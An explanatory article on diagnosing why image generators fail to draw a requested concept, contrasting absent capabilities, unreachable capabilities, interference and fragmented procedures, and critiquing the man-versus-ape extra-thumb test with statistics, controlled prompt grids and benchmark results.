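# Missing capability or separate procedures? How to tell why an image generator fails to draw a concept

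## Four explanations for a failed picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Several well-known ones, including Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until an image remains. Text-to-image models can draw things that have never been photographed, but they also fail, sometimes on requests that don't look hard. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report that ChatGPT's image generator drew an extra thumb every time they asked for a man holding up a hand with one, but never when they asked for an ape with one.

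An image generator can fail to draw a concept because it lacks the concept, but it can also fail when it has everything the picture needs. The failed picture alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

A diffusion model learns from images with captions. During training, a program adds random noise to each image, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only static remains. The network then predicts that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. Whatever the network learns about colour or shape, it learns because it helps remove noise, and training doesn't require it to form a tidy concept of either.

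*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a tutorial that covers image models too, sets out how generation then runs:

1. A text encoder, itself a neural network, converts the prompt into vectors, called an embedding.
2. The program draws the starting noise, a random array that looks like television static. One number, the seed, fixes the array, so anybody with the same seed can begin from the same static.
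3. The denoising network predicts the noise in the array, with the embedding as an extra input, and the program uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner array.
4. The program repeats step 3, fifty times, say, and the last array is the picture.

The same prompt produces a different picture when the seed changes. One bad picture may therefore result from unlucky random noise, so a serious test needs many seeds.

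Many models denoise a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). The design also feeds in the prompt through cross-attention layers, where each region of the developing image takes in more information from some words than from others. Researchers can map how heavily each word is weighted in each region.

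Most systems also exaggerate the prompt, with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the network makes two predictions, ε(c) with the prompt c and ε(∅) with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = ε(∅) + s × [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

With the guidance scale s at 1, this gives the ordinary prediction. Above 1, it magnifies the difference the prompt makes, but the images become somewhat less varied. If the word "red" doesn't change the prediction once the rest of the prompt describes a sphere, the bracket contains no redness to magnify. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, saw something like this in small models of coloured shapes. Guidance helped with an unseen combination only after a certain point in training, when other ways of forcing the combination also began to work.

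The order of the steps also matters, because early steps settle the layout and later ones add detail. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* that the later steps cannot revise a layout that conflicts with the prompt.

(The generator in the thumb test works differently. OpenAI (2025) describes it as autoregressive, which means that it produces an image as a sequence, each piece predicted from the pieces before it. The company has since released newer generators, such as the one in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Talk of starting noise and denoising steps does not carry over to an autoregressive model. The four explanations do, because they concern what a network's weights contain and what sets it in motion.)

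### One empty cell in a grid

A concept is a factor of an image that can vary on its own, such as colour, count or the presence of an extra thumb. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) reserves the word for a particular value, such as red rather than colour, but using it in both senses does no harm. The context is everything else in the requested picture. If red is the concept being tested in "a red sphere", the sphere is the context.

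Suppose a developer trains a small model on five of the six combinations below and keeps every red sphere out of the training set.

| | Cube | Cylinder | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | in training | in training | held out |
| **Blue** | in training | in training | in training |

A model that draws the red sphere anyway shows compositional generalisation, which means it correctly combines known concepts that never occurred together in training. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) run experiments on larger grids of this kind. They require every individual value to appear somewhere in the training set, since otherwise the model might fail only because it had never seen red. They distinguish composition from extrapolation, where the request falls outside the range of the training data, as when they ask a model trained on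 two to seven circles to draw nine.

A model can draw a combination even if its cell in the training grid was empty. Sethi and colleagues trained models on three quarters of a grid of 32 colour-and-shape combinations, and the models got both colour and shape right on every missing combination. So a model's failure to draw a red sphere needs an explanation. Researchers use the toy setting because outsiders do not know which combinations were missing from a commercial model's training data. A perfect red sphere from such a model may just reproduce a familiar pattern.

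### What might be wrong inside

The example model, then, draws red cubes and red cylinders without trouble, and for "a red sphere" it produces something else.

The capability may be absent, meaning that no prompt and no intervention on the network's internals makes the model produce the concept in any context. Since this model draws red cubes, the missing concept would have to be the sphere. The model would then fail to draw a blue sphere too, and the likely place to look for the cause would be the training data, where spheres were perhaps very rare.

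Cognitive scientists have long had a reason not to jump to that explanation. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind a capacity, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms without assuming anything humanlike. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand the wording of the question.

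Capability here means competence. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports that the philosophers Harding and Sharadin credit a model with a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". One lucky red sphere in two hundred attempts is not reliable success. Park and colleagues give a definition that avoids the word "tries", which is odd to apply to an image generator. They say a model can alter a concept if, starting from any class of picture in its training set, it can produce the class that differs only in that concept. They don't specify how the picture must be produced, so changing the model's internal signals counts as much as prompting it.

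Not everyone accepts the distinction for machines. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir, who holds that the behaviour of language models "directly reflects their competence", so that a failure always shows a lack of competence. I think that conclusion is too hasty for image generators.

ly dismissive of what experiments have found. Park and colleagues took models whose prompts failed to produce an unseen combination, adjusted the signals inside the network while leaving its weights alone, and got the combination. Whatever drew the correct picture was already in the weights.

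An unreachable capability is one that the model has but the ordinary prompt does not trigger. In the example, a single mechanism would be able to colour any shape red, including spheres, but the embedding of "a red sphere" would not activate it, perhaps because captions of spheres seldom mentioned a colour. "A crimson ball" might work instead. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found this gap in models that they trained on deliberately flawed data. As the data got worse, prompts soon stopped working, but changing the model's activations directly often still produced the concept.

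With interference, the prompt does trigger the red mechanism, but a strong association from the context overrides it. The grid makes this likely because every sphere in the training set was blue. Park and colleagues deliberately created such a case by deleting the word "red" from captions of red triangles and then asking for a blue triangle, which had never been in the training set. The more captions they had changed, the further the triangle's color shifted from blue through purple to red. Huberman and colleagues call the general pattern a contextual contradiction, in which the model associates one concept with a second that conflicts with a third concept in the prompt. For example, "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" tends to produce a butterfly on a flower. For "a woman writing with a dart", the model draws a pen, and the attention maps show that both "writing" and "dart" influence the region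 around the hand, but "writing" has much more influence.

Interference and an unreachable capability are easy to confuse if you look only at the images. Either would give a blue sphere, since a model with no effective instruction about colour will fall back on the colour that spheres usually had in training. A more forceful prompt may fix both. They differ in that, under interference, the network's activations contain a trace of red, but something outweighs it.

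The network may have several separate mechanisms for red, rather than the single one assumed so far. Its weights may contain one set of components that colours cubes red, another that colours cylinders red, and none that colours spheres red. Separate mechanisms like these, which produce the same concept in different contexts and do not extend to new ones, are called fragmented procedures. In this case, the question of competence has no single answer, because the model can draw red cubes and red cylinders but has no general ability to make objects red. At the extreme, it has stored the red cube as a whole, with no separate component for the colour.

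Kumar and colleagues call knowledge in this condition a fractured entangled representation, or FER. "Fractured" means that the information behind one concept is split into disconnected, redundant pieces, which are used separately in different contexts. "Entangled" means that functions that should be independent affect each other. In their example, a single set of neurons changes both a person's hair colour and the foliage in the background. They compare FER to a program full of copied and pasted code. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, or UFR. It is unified because it has "a single unbroken function for each key capability", and factored because independent capabilities don't interfere with each other. They concede that a perfect UFR may not be achievable.

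Fragmented procedures are the "fractured" part of FER, and a model could have them without much entanglement. Entanglement also differs from interference, which leaves the procedure for red intact but overrides its result. The FER hypothesis is that the usual training method, adjusting weights towards a fixed objective, tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. Its clearest support comes from tiny networks that each draw a single image, such as a skull, and it is still unclear how far it holds for large image generators.

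### Predictions and repairs

Suppose the developer now adds cones to the training set in blue, green and yellow, and again leaves out red. The four explanations, taken at their word, predict different results for requests that nobody has tried yet:

| Explanation | Blue sphere | Red sphere, reworded or forced | Red cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent capability (no spheres) | fails | fails | succeeds |
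| Unreachable capability | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds, if that phrase triggers red |
| Interference | succeeds | succeeds with a strong enough push | succeeds |
| Fragmented procedures | succeeds | fails | fails |

The cones come in several colours because if they were all blue, an association between cones and blue could make the red cone fail too, and that failure would no longer distinguish interference from fragmentation. Real models will fit the table less neatly, since one network can have several of these faults at once.

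The explanations also call for different repairs. A model that never learned to draw spheres needs training on pictures of spheres, and rewording the prompt won't help. If the model has the capability but the prompt doesn't reach it, the repair is better captions or controls that bypass the prompt. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recommend such controls to companies as a cheaper option than retraining. To counter interference, Huberman and colleagues change the prompt partway through the denoising. When they asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, their model drew a night scene with a moon. When they began with a dog and a bird and switched to the wolf and the bat once the daylight was in place, it drew the scene correctly, with no change to its weights.

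If the cause is fragmentation, adding red spheres to the training set would fix the red sphere but might leave the red cone as broken as before. A developer who tested only the red sphere would think the problem was solved. Training on a wider range of combinations looks more promising. Sethi and colleagues got higher accuracy on missing combinations by including more combinations while keeping the total number of images fixed. Adding more images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. These results measure only what the models draw, so they do not show whether the separate procedures have merged.

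Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, try to improve a network's internal representation directly. They train a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and reward the first for activity that compresses well, on the theory that regular patterns are easier to compress than a patchwork. With this method, small networks that draw a butterfly were visibly more orderly inside, and a network learning division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock) needed less than a tenth of the usual training steps to solve problems outside its training set. The researchers did not try the method on a text-to-image model.

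## Testing with paired prompts

The easiest test to run needs only a text box. A tester writes two prompts that differ in one word or phrase (paired prompts, or what linguists call a minimal pair) and compares the pictures. If the concept appears in one context but not the other, the context must have something to do with the failure. The prompts for a man with an extra thumb and an ape with an extra thumb are such a pair. They are a good starting point, partly because it is easy to conclude too much from them.

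### The man and the ape

Kumar and colleagues tested the image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 as part of GPT-4o. They asked for "an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb stuck onto it". The generator failed every time, but it succeeded every time when they changed only "ape" to "man". Apes and people both have five digits on each hand, so the request makes equal sense for both. The three ape pictures they show go wrong in different ways. One ape has two extra thumbs and only three fingers. The second also has two extra thumbs. The third holds up both hands, each of them a finger short and neither with an extra thumb.

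The pictures of men show that the model has the concept of an extra thumb, though the ape pictures alone would suggest that it doesn't. Kumar and colleagues infer "two fractured and redundant procedures" for drawing a hand with a particular arrangement of fingers, since whatever adds a thumb to a man's hand doesn't seem to carry over to an ape's. From the kinds of mistakes in the ape pictures, they also suspect that drawing a normal ape hand is somewhat entangled with arranging its fingers. In the same passage they call the result both "evidence" and a "hint".

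They also give two pairs of prompts for language models, with three trials per prompt. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers every time, but it answered ten every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. In all three trials, GPT-4o replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list of seven without changing the others. When the list contained the words of "I am coming for tomorrow that way" instead, it failed every time, wrongly changing the second word as well.

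The word pair is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4o had replaced "I" with "You" or "We", so leaving "am" in place would have produced "You am" or "We am". A model with a general procedure for replacing items by position could still make this mistake because of interference from English grammar, which strongly favors changing the verb. Kumar and colleagues also notice the grammar and take it as a sign of entanglement, but a list of unrelated words would have been a fairer comparison for the list of numbers.

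### Other reasons for the split

The thumb pair shows that the generator has the capability, since a prompt about a man brought it out. Most other explanations are still open, including some that have nothing to do with thumbs.

If interference were the cause, we would expect the generator to draw the usual picture, as it did with the blue spheres, and give the apes ordinary hands. Only the third picture comes close to that, and even there the hands have too few fingers. The other two pictures are hard for fragmentation to explain as well, because a network with no procedure for putting an extra thumb on an ape should not have drawn two. Something in the network responded to the request but added too many thumbs. Perhaps the network has a separate, worse procedure for apes, or a single procedure that works badly on unfamiliar hands.

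The generator may simply have been bad at drawing ape hands. At least two of the three pictures have the wrong number of ordinary fingers, although the prompt didn't ask for those to change. Without a picture of an ape holding up a normal hand, we can't tell how much of the failure was specific to the thumb.

The successes need a comparison too, because extra digits also turn up by accident. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten plain prompts for a single human hand and scored any picture with six or more fingers as an error. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) has more recent examples of hands with extra or missing fingers. If a generator often draws six digits on a man when the prompt doesn't ask for them, some of its successes with the extra thumb are luck.

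Finally, the image model may not have received the two prompts as the tester typed them. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a documentation page for programmers, the chat model automatically revises the prompt before an image model draws it. In the page's example, the request is for a cat hugging an otter, and the revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A revision like that could easily describe the thumb more clearly for the man than for the ape, or omit it altogether. The Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* warns that ChatGPT is more likely to change a prompt that lacks description, as the thumb prompts do, and that earlier pictures in the same chat can affect later ones. If a revision caused the difference in results, the test has found a fault in the chat model and provides little evidence about the image generator.

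### How little three trials prove

Suppose the generator draws the ape correctly 63% of the time. The chance that three independent attempts all fail is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. By the usual standard (a one-sided 95% bound), zero successes out of three is therefore compatible with any true success rate up to 63%. Likewise, three out of three is compatible with a rate as low as 37%. These ranges overlap, so three trials per prompt are too few to establish that the rates differ.

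Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose three of six pictures come out right and the word "ape" has no influence on which. There are 20 ways to choose the three. In one of them all three successes come from the prompt with the man, and in another all three come from the prompt with the ape, so a split this complete happens by chance 2 times in 20, which gives p = 0.10. The two language pairs have the same numbers and therefore the same problem. One more trial on each side would have helped, because a split of four against none happens by chance only 2 times in 70.

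Kumar and colleagues may have made more than three pictures of the ape before they wrote "always", but they give no count for either animal. They also searched for examples, which is necessary to find out whether such failures exist but makes a clean split less surprising. If a generator gets half its pictures right whatever the context, a pair of prompts with three pictures each has a 1 in 32 chance of splitting three against none in either direction. Somebody who tries thirty such pairs should expect about one to split this way by chance. The remedy is to rerun the promising pair with new seeds and count only the second run.

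Generating more pictures narrows the range of plausible success rates quickly at first. Zero successes out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, out of 20 with up to 14%, and out of 100 with up to 3%. But these limits apply only to one wording of one request. A thousand pictures of the ape wouldn't measure how often the generator succeeds at drawing a gorilla, or an ape with an extra ear.

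### A grid in place of a pair

A better experiment varies the concept and the context separately:

1. Write four prompts, for a man and an ape, each with a normal hand and with an extra thumb. Keep the wording the same apart from those two choices.
2. Do the same for other contexts, such as a child, a gorilla, a robot and a marble statue, and for other concepts, such as a missing finger or a ring.
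3. Decide how many pictures to make and what counts as a success before looking at any results. For the extra thumb, that might be one hand with four fingers and exactly two thumbs.
4. Make at least twenty pictures for each prompt, each from a different seed and in a fresh session. Where the model allows it, use the same set of seeds for all four prompts, so that each starting noise produces one picture of each kind.
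5. Send the prompt to the image model unaltered, or at least save the version that the model received.
6. Mix all the pictures together and have people score them without seeing the prompts.

With some commercial products, a tester can follow only part of this. OpenAI's documentation for its image tool lists options for size, quality and background but none for a seed. The tool does have a field that shows the revised prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that with the company's current models, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Flare, a programmer can also call the image model directly instead of going through a chat model.

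The grid contains two kinds of pair. Two prompts in the same row have different concepts but the same context. PairComp, a benchmark from *FocusDiff* (2025), consists of pairs like this, such as three eggs against two eggs, or a purple umbrella against a green one. They show whether the model responds to the word at all. Two prompts in the same column put one concept in different contexts, as in the thumb test. Interpreting the thumb test requires both kinds of pair.

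Here is an example with invented numbers, each out of 20 pictures:

| | Normal hand | Extra thumb |
|---|---|---|
| **Man** | 19 | 17 |
| **Ape** | 15 | 3 |

The original test compares only the right-hand column, 17 against 3. That exaggerates the problem, because the model also has some trouble with ordinary ape hands. To correct for this, suppose that one shared procedure adds the thumb and that it fails equally often whatever the hand belongs to. For the man, asking for the thumb lowers the successes from 19 to 17, so the procedure works about 89% of the time when the hand itself is sound. The same procedure on the ape should then give

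15 × 17/19 ≈ 13 successes.

The model succeeded in 3, so the gap to explain is about ten pictures rather than fourteen. This gap is probably not due to chance, since the ratio of observed to expected successes is 0.22, with a rough 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.67. With twenty pictures per cell, we can be fairly confident that the ape makes the extra thumb harder to draw, but not at all confident about how much harder.

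If the model had drawn only 4 normal ape hands out of 20, the expected number of extra thumbs would fall to between 3 and 4, so 3 successes would not be surprising. The thumb procedure might then work well on apes but have few normal ape hands to work on. The original pair of prompts would have given the same results in both cases.

The left column also shows how often extra thumbs appear by accident. In the man row, 19 of the 20 ordinary hands were normal, so at most one had an extra thumb, and the 17 successes must come from the prompt. If six of the ordinary hands had shown an extra thumb, perhaps six of the 17 successes would have been accidents too.

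A result like 19, 17, 15 and 3 means that the model can draw an ape's hand and can add a thumb, but can't reliably do both at once. If the training set had no apes with extra thumbs, this is a failure of compositional generalisation, whatever its cause. The grid can't identify that cause, which could be fragmented procedures, a shared procedure that the usual look of an ape's hand overrides, or a shared procedure that the prompt about an ape doesn't trigger.

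Extra rows and columns narrow the choice of explanations a little. If the generator also fails to draw the ape with a ring or a missing finger, the problem is less with thumbs than with changing an ape's hand at all. If it succeeds with the gorilla and the statue but not the ape, it is unlikely to have one procedure for people and another for everything else.

Some informal results already suggest that the boundary isn't simply between people and animals. In July 2025, Ernest Davis tried odd requests on GPT-4o's image generator, then a few months old. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) reports that GPT-4o drew a rabbit with four ears, a deer with two heads and a cat with human hands correctly at the first attempt. It failed three times to replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's. The first and third pictures kept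 the ordinary wings as well, and the second also replaced the stabilizers. These are mostly single pictures, and Davis described the mistake in the same chat after each failure, so the later attempts are not independent. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4o could alter body parts only on humans.

### The horse that rides the astronaut

Critics of image generators were using paired prompts years before the extra thumb example. The most famous pair swaps two roles. In 2022, OpenAI and Google showed pictures of an astronaut riding a horse, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked what would happen with a horse riding an astronaut. He examined four attempts from Google's Imagen, and all were wrong. Three years later, in *Image generation*, Marcus tried Imagen 4, which also got none out of four right, though that result is compatible with a success rate of up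 to 53%. He also notes that someone with enough skill may be able to coax a particular image out of a model, but that doesn't mean the model will reliably interpret the prompt.

Unlike the thumb test, a role swap uses exactly the same words in both prompts, so the failure can't be due to a word the model has barely learned. But one version is nearly always stranger than the other, which makes interference more likely. Even a fairly ordinary reversal can cause trouble. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew a dog chasing a cat correctly 21 times out of 30, and did far worse with a cat chasing a dog. In the failed pictures, the animals either ignored each other or had swapped roles.

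The most careful version of this test is in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They tested DALL·E 3 on 30 pairs of prompts, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit and the reverse, a rabbit chasing a tiger. GPT-4 sometimes rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, so they instructed it not to and retried until the final prompt was identical to the original. They generated ten pictures for each prompt and asked people to pick those that matched it. People picked significantly fewer pictures for the reversed prompts (t(29) = 3.668, p = 0.001).

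Their set also contains a control that the horse and the astronaut lack. Some relations, such as "near" and "touching", are symmetric, so reversing them changes the order of the words but not the scene. For those two, the reversal made almost no difference, while "on", "in" and "chasing" suffered badly. Word order alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. ("Helping", which is not symmetric, also came through nearly unharmed, and Fu and colleagues don't explain why.)

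They suspect that the reversed scenes fail because the training data contained so few like them. To check, they had GPT-3 estimate the probability of each prompt's wording and compared this with how well the pictures matched the prompt. The correlation was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.09. Either rarity explains very little of the failure, or the probability of a sentence is a poor guide to what DALL·E 3 saw in training. The second seems at least as likely, since many common sentences describe scenes that people rarely photograph.

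Evaluations now routinely test role reversal. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a benchmark of the ways image generators fail, includes a prompt for a unicorn riding a man on the moon.

### Who counts the thumbs?

One person can check twenty pictures for each of four prompts by hand, but testing several contexts and concepts soon produces hundreds of pictures. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and returns text, can judge them instead, though it can be very unreliable at judging unusual body parts.

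In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) collected 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. When people answered multiple-choice questions about the number of parts, they were right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers on the altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number. Warning the models that some pictures were digitally altered raised their average on the altered ones only to 53.8%. An earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), found that models averaged about 2% accuracy when counting the legs of animals shown with one extra leg.

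Models can also miscount fingers in pictures of hands. On one question in *CDH-Bench* (2026) about a picture of hands with the wrong number of fingers, a model went back and forth at length over which hand had six, then answered incorrectly. A commenter on the newsletter AGI Friday reported in August 2026 that one recent chat model repeatedly miscounted a six-fingered hand until told to count systematically. Another, Claude Opus 5, counted the same hand correctly.

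This kind of error biases the grid rather than just adding noise. A judge that assumes five digits will mark normal hands correctly but reject many good pictures of extra thumbs, so its errors fall in one column. They may also be more common in one row than another. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models gave the usual number for 73% of altered pictures of bugs but only 9% of altered pictures of housing. If a judge were that much more likely to assume the usual number for apes than for men, it would produce a split pair even from a generator that drew every picture perfectly.

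Older automatic scores are no safer to rely on. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared twelve of them with human ratings of 2,400 pictures and found that none was reliable across all kinds of prompt. For the number of objects, the best score had a correlation of 0.526 with the human ratings. The popular CLIPScore, which measures how similar a picture and its caption are, reached only 0.223.

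A tester who wants to use a model as a judge should first have two people score a sample from every cell and check the model against them cell by cell, because an overall figure can hide weaker agreement in some cells. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* for a benchmark of ordinary and impossible scenes. Two people rated 1,000 pictures without knowing which generator had made them or how the model judges and the other person had rated them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.85. Their agreement with the two model judges was 0.71 and 0.76 overall, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on the impossible scenes, which matter most.

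People make mistakes too, especially with crowded pictures. In one condition of *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a study of number words that reuses the same starting noise, the first two human counts agreed on only 5 of 16 pictures. Counting the digits on a six-digit hand is easier, but deciding which of an ape's digits are thumbs may not be, so the scoring rule should allow "can't tell".

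### Newer generators

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the thumb test on a 2026 model, so its current failure rate is unknown. The closest test is by the blogger Will Keleher, who asks every new generator for a spider silhouette without its left front leg. *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test* reports that Google's model still drew all eight legs, although the output included text acknowledging the failure. OpenAI's model came closer in the next test, described in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*. It removed a leg, but the wrong one, and requests for a correction led to a spider with five legs. Keleher used a single prompt with no paired prompt for comparison, and the problem may be with left and right as much as with legs.

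Larger evaluations give some idea of how often current models fail on unusual requests in general. The benchmark by Lei and colleagues has 1,092 scenarios. Each includes an ordinary prompt and a counterfactual one, which changes a law of nature or society and spells out what the picture should show as a result. These are average scores between 0 and 1, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

| Generator | Ordinary | Counterfactual |
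|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 |

All fourteen generators tested did worse on the counterfactual prompts. The benchmark includes a version of the normal-hand control: if a generator scores below 0.5 on the ordinary scene, its counterfactual score for that scenario is set to zero. This keeps lucky successes from counting, but it also means that poor drawing in general lowers both scores, so part of the large drop for the weaker models may have nothing to do with the changed laws. Excluding those scenarios instead of setting them to zero would have separated the two effects.

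A smaller experiment in the same work is closer to the man and the ape. Lei and colleagues took 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, used Gemini 3 Pro to find a common counterpart for each, and tested ten openly available models on both. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. They handled most of the rare pairs fairly well, but every model scored lower on them than on the common pairs. Even a model that averages 0.90 could fail every time on several individual pairs.

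The best commercial systems also still miscount. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, gave four of them the 48 hardest descriptions from a large set of photographs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image (also called Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Both lost points mainly for wrong numbers of objects and for geometric faults, which include extra and missing limbs. These scores rank the systems but cannot show why a given picture failed, because each system drew only one picture per prompt and no prompt was paired with an easier one.

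There is also some evidence that image generators can produce these pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues made their four-eared rabbits with Nano Banana by first generating a normal animal and then asking the same model to change the number of parts. They repeated this until each picture passed a human check, so the finished collection doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

### When both prompts succeed

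If a new model passes the thumb test, with twenty good images of men and twenty of apes, that is almost no evidence about whether it draws thumbs with one procedure or two. A network with one shared procedure would pass, and so would a network with a good procedure for men and another for apes. A failure is more informative, because a shared procedure should normally work in both contexts, while separate procedures leave gaps wherever the training data were thin. A well-controlled failure is therefore evidence against sharing, though not proof, since interference can produce the same gap.

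One of the small networks that Kumar and colleagues trained draws a symmetrical skull with no visible errors, yet it builds the left and right halves separately. They add that when a later model no longer makes a mistake like GPT-3's with the chickens, the cause could be better coverage of the same fragmented knowledge.

A pass would be stronger evidence if the tester knew that the training set contained no apes with extra thumbs or anything similar, since separate procedures don't extend to new contexts. Outsiders can't know whether a commercial generator's training set contained such images.

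## Trying other prompts before declaring a concept missing

Suppose the ape with the extra thumb had come out right in 0 of 20 pictures. All 20 came from the same prompt, so they wouldn't show that the model can't draw such an ape, and trying a different prompt takes almost no effort.

An image generator can draw a combination of concepts if any prompt reliably produces the picture, no matter how many other prompts failed first. Failure on every prompt tried shows only that those prompts don't work.

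### Rewording the request

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, tested how much a paraphrase helps. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite captions to be easier to draw without changing the meaning, and gave both versions to Stable Diffusion 3. The captions, 40 in each category, describe things like a hairy frog, a banana-shaped apple or a yawning crab. GPT-4o also scored the pictures out of 100. The last column is for a method, discussed again below, that mixes in an easier prompt.

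| Unusual feature | Original | Paraphrased | Mixed with an easier prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 49.4 | 64.4 | 89.4 |
| Shape | 76.3 | 65.6 | 79.4 |
| Texture | 53.1 | 55.6 | 81.9 |
| Action | 71.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| Several at once | 65.0 | 65.6 | 72.5 |

Paraphrasing helped a lot with properties and actions but gave worse results for shapes, so a tester who tries only one rewording may end up with a worse prompt than the original. Some of these differences may be due to chance because the scores come from a single seed.

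Sometimes asking for a thing explicitly is what goes wrong. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, separate what a model draws by default from what it can draw when asked (the name combines "Does-It Metric" and "Can-It Metric"). For the first they use plain prompts, such as "A table in a living room". For the second they add one attribute, such as metal. They generate 30 pictures for each of 14,641 prompts of the second kind, and as many again from the plain ones. A vision-language model then estimates how likely each picture is to show each attribute:

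attribute's score = its average over the pictures − the average for its rivals

If the tables average 0.9 for wood and 0.1 each for metal, glass and plastic, wood scores 0.8. This is the Does-It score if the prompt is plain, and the Can-It score for the requested attribute if the prompt is explicit. A negative Can-It score means the rivals showed up more than the requested attribute.

By default, the four tested models strongly favoured passenger aeroplanes and wooden tables, but some could draw military aeroplanes and glass tables when prompted for them. The defaults mostly follow the training data. For a model with a known training set, the Does-It scores of its pictures correlated at 0.85 with those of the training images.

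A few attributes showed the opposite pattern. One model drew birds with closed wings when the prompt mentioned only a bird, but struggled when the prompt asked for closed wings. Another model had the same trouble with full refrigerators. The models clearly have these capabilities, but the explicit request fails to elicit them. A search should therefore include prompts that only imply the attribute, such as "a bird asleep on a branch". It should also avoid negatives. All four models tended to put pillows on a bed "without pillows", so "a bare mattress" might work better.

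Teotia and colleagues point out that a model with a low Can-It score for an attribute may still be able to produce it by some means other than an explicit prompt, so they don't treat a low score as proof that the model lacks the capability.

### Changing the starting noise

Some seeds are consistently better than others. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew two objects correctly in 14 of 16 pictures with one seed and 3 of 16 with another. They picked that pair as an illustration, but accuracy also varied in a larger test of five seeds with 480 pictures each, from 28.3% to 41.0%. With new kinds of object, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%. The seed sets the starting noise, which influences where the objects go, and some layouts leave more room for them.

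A tester who tries every prompt with the same three seeds may keep getting the same bad layouts. Sharing seeds makes sense when comparing two prompts, but a tester searching for a prompt that works should use fresh seeds for each one.

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023), in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, went further and searched for starting noise that would produce good pictures. About a quarter of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, had fewer than 10,000 examples in Stable Diffusion's training data, and the model drew them poorly. The researchers wanted to know whether the network still encoded these categories. SeedSelect, their method, starts from a few real photographs of the category. It generates a picture, measures how much it differs from the photographs, and adjusts the starting noise to reduce the difference,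 without changing the network's weights. For the rarest categories, people preferred SeedSelect's pictures 69% of the time and those from a version of the model with extra training on the category 16% of the time, and chose neither the rest of the time.

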